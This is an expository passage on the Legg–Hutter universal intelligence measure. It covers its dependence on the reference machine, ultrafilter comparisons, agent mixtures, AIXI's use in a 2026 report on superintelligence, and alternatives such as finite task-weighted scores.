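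Alexander and Pedersen use the same cancellation to calculate some scores exactly, which is rarely possible for Υ. They build a machine that is symmetric except for one environment, which has a one-bit program while its mirror image has a two-bit program. For an agent that ignores rewards, all the other environments cancel out, so the agent's score is (1/2 − 1/4) times its value in that one environment.

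Their exception is a "Garden of Eden", which gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it away the first time the agent takes a forbidden action. One agent takes that action 1% of the time and another 99% of the time. The first has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100 steps, while the second has only a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding it for three. But given unlimited time, both are certain to take it, so both have an expected total reward of 0 and score 0.

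Alexander and Pedersen remove the tie by letting scores be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Discounting would also remove it, because a later loss would count for less. With γ = 0.95, the values in the garden are about 0.84 and 0.05. Both remedies change how the measure adds up rewards, but neither determines which reference machine to use.

### Comparing agents by a vote

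*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) does not use program lengths, so it needs no reference machine. It compares deterministic agents two at a time, without scoring them. It treats the environments as voters in an election, where each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie.

The difficulty is how to count infinitely many votes. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem in economics shows that any rule meeting a few mild conditions makes one voter a dictator, whose preference always decides the result. With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, a list of winning coalitions that meets four conditions:

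- The empty coalition does not win.
- A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters who belong to both of two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition.
- Of any coalition and the voters outside it, one wins.

The third condition keeps the comparisons consistent. Suppose the environments that favour A over B win, and so do those that favour B over C. The environments in both groups favour A over C, and under the third condition they win too.

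Some ultrafilters have a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. Alexander rejects these because, for any agent and any one environment, another agent can earn the same reward in that environment by blindly replaying the first agent's actions. Under the remaining ultrafilters, called free, no finite group of environments can decide a comparison by itself, so a single favoured environment like those that reverse rankings under Υ has no effect.

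However, different free ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose the voters are all the computable deterministic environments, and two agents act differently after some history that both can reach. Each agent then has a buddy environment, like those in the previous section, that rewards its choice. Varying the observations that follow gives infinitely many such environments for each agent. Any infinite set of voters wins under some free ultrafilter, so one ultrafilter ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot write one down, so nobody could determine which of two such agents ranks higher, even after agreeing on which ultrafilter to use.

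## Which claims about intelligence survive a change of machine

Even if no reference machine is special, some statements about Υ may be true on all of them. Markus Müller, who in 2010 failed to find natural weights for the machines, has since used this idea in the philosophy of physics. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate Müller's theory that the chance of an observer's next experience depends on program lengths on a universal machine. The theory doesn't single out a machine, and its only statistical claims are those that hold on every universal machine.

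Many claims about prediction survive a change of reference machine, because predictors based on different machines converge. Far fewer claims about the Legg–Hutter measure Υ survive, because a suitable machine can reverse how Υ ranks almost any two agents.

### Rankings that no machine can produce

With more than two agents, some orders are impossible. For example, suppose four agents act alike except at the second step, when each has just observed a 0 or a 1. Agent (a, b) does a after a 0 and b after a 1, so (0,0) always does 0, (1,1) always does 1, (0,1) copies the observation and (1,0) does the opposite.

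An agent's expected reward in any environment has one part from the cases where it sees a 0 and another from the cases where it sees a 1. The choice a affects only one part, and b only the other. Between them, (0,0) and (1,1) make each choice once after each observation, and so do (0,1) and (1,0). The two pairs therefore have the same total reward in every environment, and adding up the environments with any weights preserves the equality:

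Υ(0,0) + Υ(1,1) = Υ(0,1) + Υ(1,0).

The derivation is simple, and the equation holds on every machine. If (0,0) scores 0.5 and the two agents that react to the observation score 0.3 and 0.4, then (1,1) must score 0.2. The two agents that ignore the observation can never both outrank the two that react to it, and the reverse is also impossible. There are 24 ways to rank four agents without ties, and only 8 are consistent with the equation. In all 8, the lowest-ranked agent makes the opposite choice from the highest-ranked agent after each observation. But each of the 8 occurs on some machine, so the choice of machine still determines which agent comes first.

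In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved more general results that also hold for any weights. They study an agent that randomly picks one of several other agents at the start and acts as that agent throughout. If it picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, its expected reward in every environment is 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's, so its score is the same average of their scores.

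A policy is a rule for choosing actions from histories, so it cannot store the result of the draw. Alexander and colleagues use the agent's past actions as the record instead. Before each action, the mixture calculates how probable its past actions would have been for each member, and weights the members' next actions accordingly. Suppose A always does 0, B always does 1 and the odds are even. The mixture's first action is random. If it is 0, only A could have done it, so the mixture does 0 from then on. An agent that tossed a coin at every step would behave differently, and it could outscore both A and B in an environment that rewards switching between 0 and 1.

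So a mixture can't score above all its members or below all of them on any machine. The four-agent equation also follows, although Alexander and colleagues don't state it. An even mixture of (0,0) and (1,1) behaves the same as an even mixture of (0,1) and (1,0), because both respond to either observation with a coin toss.

They also prove that if an agent outscores all agents whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own, it must be deterministic in every situation it can reach. Suppose an agent outputs 0 with probability 0.6 after some history. Its score is the average of the scores of two versions of itself, one with probability 0.61 and one with 0.59, so the two versions can't both score lower. The random agent can outscore Legg and Hutter's table-building agent, as it did on the machine in an earlier example. But the random agent's score is an average of the scores of deterministic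 agents that each follow one fixed sequence of coin tosses, so at least one of them scores at least as high on that machine.

On the symmetric machines, which give an environment and its mirror image equal weight, two agents have opposite scores if one seeks punishments exactly as the other seeks rewards. The sensible and contrary agents described earlier are such a pair. At most one agent in a pair can have a positive score, but which one depends on the machine.

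All these results relate agents that are variations or combinations of one another. They do not show which of two independently designed systems, such as two language models, is more intelligent.

### The score in *From AGI to ASI*

Legg and Hutter still use the measure in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on AI beyond human level. The report defines "AGI" as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report doesn't set exact thresholds, because it treats the Legg–Hutter score as a continuum that runs through AGI and ASI and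 ends with AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) had already described a continuous scale from the simplest reactive agents to AIXI.

The scale is continuous on any reference machine. If two agents have different scores, mixtures of them can reach every score in between. The working definitions of AGI and ASI don't depend on the machine either, since they compare systems with people on human tasks. But Genewein and colleagues also assume that an ASI has a significantly higher Legg–Hutter score than an AGI, and this requires a suitable machine. An ASI could be better than an AGI at everything people care about and still score lower on a machine that gives enough weight to an environment where the ASI does worse.

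Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of the measure. This is true if AIXI and the measure use the same machine, a condition that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states explicitly. Each machine has its own AIXI, which scores highest on that machine's measure, so there is no single best agent. An agent that becomes more like one machine's AIXI may score lower on another machine's measure. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but call it a "relative theory".

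Genewein and colleagues grant that a specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer with its training method, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. But they write that AIXI, given the same training data, is guaranteed to win eventually as the set broadens towards all computable tasks.

Suppose that on a fixed machine, AIXI leads the specialist by 0.01 on Υ, and a benchmark adds environments one by one with the weights they have in Υ. Once the missing environments have a total weight below 0.01, they can't account for the whole lead, so AIXI is ahead on the benchmark too.

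The argument depends on those particular weights as well as a broad range of tasks. If the benchmark uses another machine's weights, its total approaches a different value, on which the specialist may score higher. Ordinary benchmarks often weight their tasks equally, so with 1,000 tasks each counts for 0.1%, however simple it is, and the total doesn't approach Υ.

The guarantee still allows a specialist to stay ahead of AIXI forever in the specialist's own environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies agents that learn to do as well as possible in every computable environment. The strong version of this requirement is that the agent's shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero, and the paper proves that no agent achieves it. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero. Some incomputable agents achieve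 this under some kinds of discounting, but AIXI in general does not, because it explores too little.

Genewein and colleagues write that giving simpler environments a higher probability is not arbitrary, because it has a mathematical motivation from first principles. Those principles support a family of priors, with one or more for each reference machine, and the family includes the dogmatic prior. In the same passage, they acknowledge that no discounting scheme is uniquely right and that someone has to choose one. Choosing a reference machine is the same kind of choice. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "nearly parameter-free", and the reference machine is one of the parameters that remain.

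Genewein and colleagues discuss the machine when considering the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be irrelevant to ours. One could respond by choosing a different machine, which would change the weights of those worlds. They note that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, but concede that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

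The argument about the limit works for prediction, but Leike and Hutter know of no invariance theorem for AIXI. Training on more data could help, but choosing the data is much like choosing a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a machine with a finite store of knowledge is equivalent to another machine with that knowledge built in.

The authors say their use of the score is "not literal" and is meant for thinking about what happens as the range of tasks widens. If all computable tasks seem too many, they suggest giving more weight to tasks of current or future human interest, or keeping only those tasks, although keeping only those would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. This defence is reasonable for most of the report, which discusses computing power, new algorithms, groups of agents and self-improvement without calculating anyone's score. It doesn't work for the claim that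 AI progress has one well-understood endpoint, because that claim relies on the mathematics.

### An objection to Occam's razor

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, raise an objection to the measure that would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. They welcome judging decisions in a wide range of environments but reject Occam's razor as a way to weight them. They argue that people interpret "simplicity" very differently, and say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The world contains both simple and complex things, such as particles and the galaxies they form. They accept that simplicity has a role in machine learning, but the defence of that role they quote, from Sterkenburg, doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

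Simplicity has an exact meaning on a fixed machine, so the charge of vagueness applies only to the choice of machine. The objection about truth is harder to answer. There are infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others, but the favoured ones need not resemble the real world. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) justifies favouring simple environments differently, arguing that a test should reward agents for applying Occam's razor correctly because people generally consider that intelligent. This makes the razor part of what the test measures and requires no claim about which worlds are likely. The examiner still needs a machine to decide what counts as applying the razor correctly.

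Dominitz and Manski prefer to use decision theory, starting from a stated set of possible environments. The decision maker first discards any option if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The decision maker then chooses among the remaining options by some reasonable rule, since there is rarely a single best one.

This method needs a limited set of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set contains all computable environments, so the first step would then discard none. With a smaller set, some comparisons need no weights, but others depend on the rule used to compare policies. Suppose there are two environments, and policy P scores 1 in one and 0 in the other, while policy Q scores 0.4 in both. P has the higher average if the environments have equal weight, but Q has the better worst case.

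### Why exploration helps agents but not the measure

Dominitz and Manski focus mainly on missing data, including the outcomes of options that nobody took. A doctor who gives a patient treatment A never sees how that patient would have done on treatment B, and giving A to more patients doesn't help. Filling the gap requires a different type of data or an assumption about the unseen outcomes.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem, because it never sees what happens when it disobeys. The proposed remedies also either improve the assumptions (the prior) or make the agent explore so that it collects different data. Leike and Hutter mention optimism and an extra exploration component, similar to the exploration of agents that seek knowledge for its own sake. An optimistic agent acts on a favourable hypothesis until the evidence contradicts it, so it would find out whether disobedience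 really ends all reward.

In an online discussion of the result in 2015, one commenter proposed a learning phase in which an operator forces the agent to try various actions. Against the simplest dogmatic prior, one forced deviation can be enough, because if the agent receives any reward afterwards, it learns that disobedience doesn't end all reward. But another commenter asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. A prior might favour a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no safe training could rule out that world. This commenter wanted a prior that would make the agent explore sensibly without being forced, but did not define one.

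Others preferred to have the agent balance exploration against using what it knows. If an exploring agent survives, it will eventually learn the truth on any machine. But trying everything includes trying things that could kill it. One commenter imagined an experiment that would decide between two theories of physics, but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the theories are beforehand, so exploration doesn't remove the need for a good prior. The danger is much smaller in a video game, where the agent can start again.

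Υ depends just as much on the reference machine when an agent explores successfully. The agent can use evidence to correct its prior, but its observations don't change the weights in Υ, which define the test. On the machine described earlier that favours doing nothing, an agent that explores at its first step scores close to 0, whatever it learns later.

The weak criterion that Lattimore and Hutter studied needs no weights, so it is the same on every machine. But it sets no limit on how long an agent may take to learn. With discounting, an agent that takes a million steps to learn may have missed almost all the reward that counts by the time it performs well. The criterion also compares an agent only with what is still possible in its current situation, so an agent that has ruined all its prospects counts as optimal from then on.

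Newer versions of AIXI also require a choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as the rest of it. These agents also start from a prior that favours simple worlds. If an agent's hypotheses include the world it is in, its behaviour converges towards an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. This is a weak guarantee, because a dogmatic AIXI's policy is also a best response to its own beliefs.

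### Stating the range of tasks openly

Another option is to give up the universal range and say which tasks count. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the energy that intelligence requires, starts from the Legg–Hutter formula but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. Each task has a weight, and the system's performance on it is between 0 and 1. The score is the sum of weight times performance:

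I(π) = w₁P₁(π) + w₂P₂(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π).

A score based on a stated list of tasks and weights can be measured and doesn't depend on the reference machine. Different weights can still reverse a ranking. If one system scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks and another scores 0.5 and 0.8, the first is ahead with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second is ahead with equal weights. But anyone can see the weights and argue about them, which is much harder when they result from program lengths on an unspecified machine. Because the score covers only the listed tasks, it can't support claims about intelligence in general or about an upper limit.

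*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also defines intelligence relative to a domain of inputs and outputs, and calls this "not a defect". Its measure, intelligence density, depends on both what a system can do and the system's size. A neural network's size is the total size of its weights, and a look-up table's is the number of entries times the bits in each.

This gives up Legg and Hutter's principle that only behaviour matters. If a table and a program always give the same answers, the larger one scores lower, by an amount that depends on the domain. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and one for numbers from 0 to 999 has a million, while a general program for addition stays the same size. The definition still depends partly on the reference machine, because its theoretical standard for whether a system's outputs are independent of one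 another is Kolmogorov complexity, which differs between machines by at most a constant.
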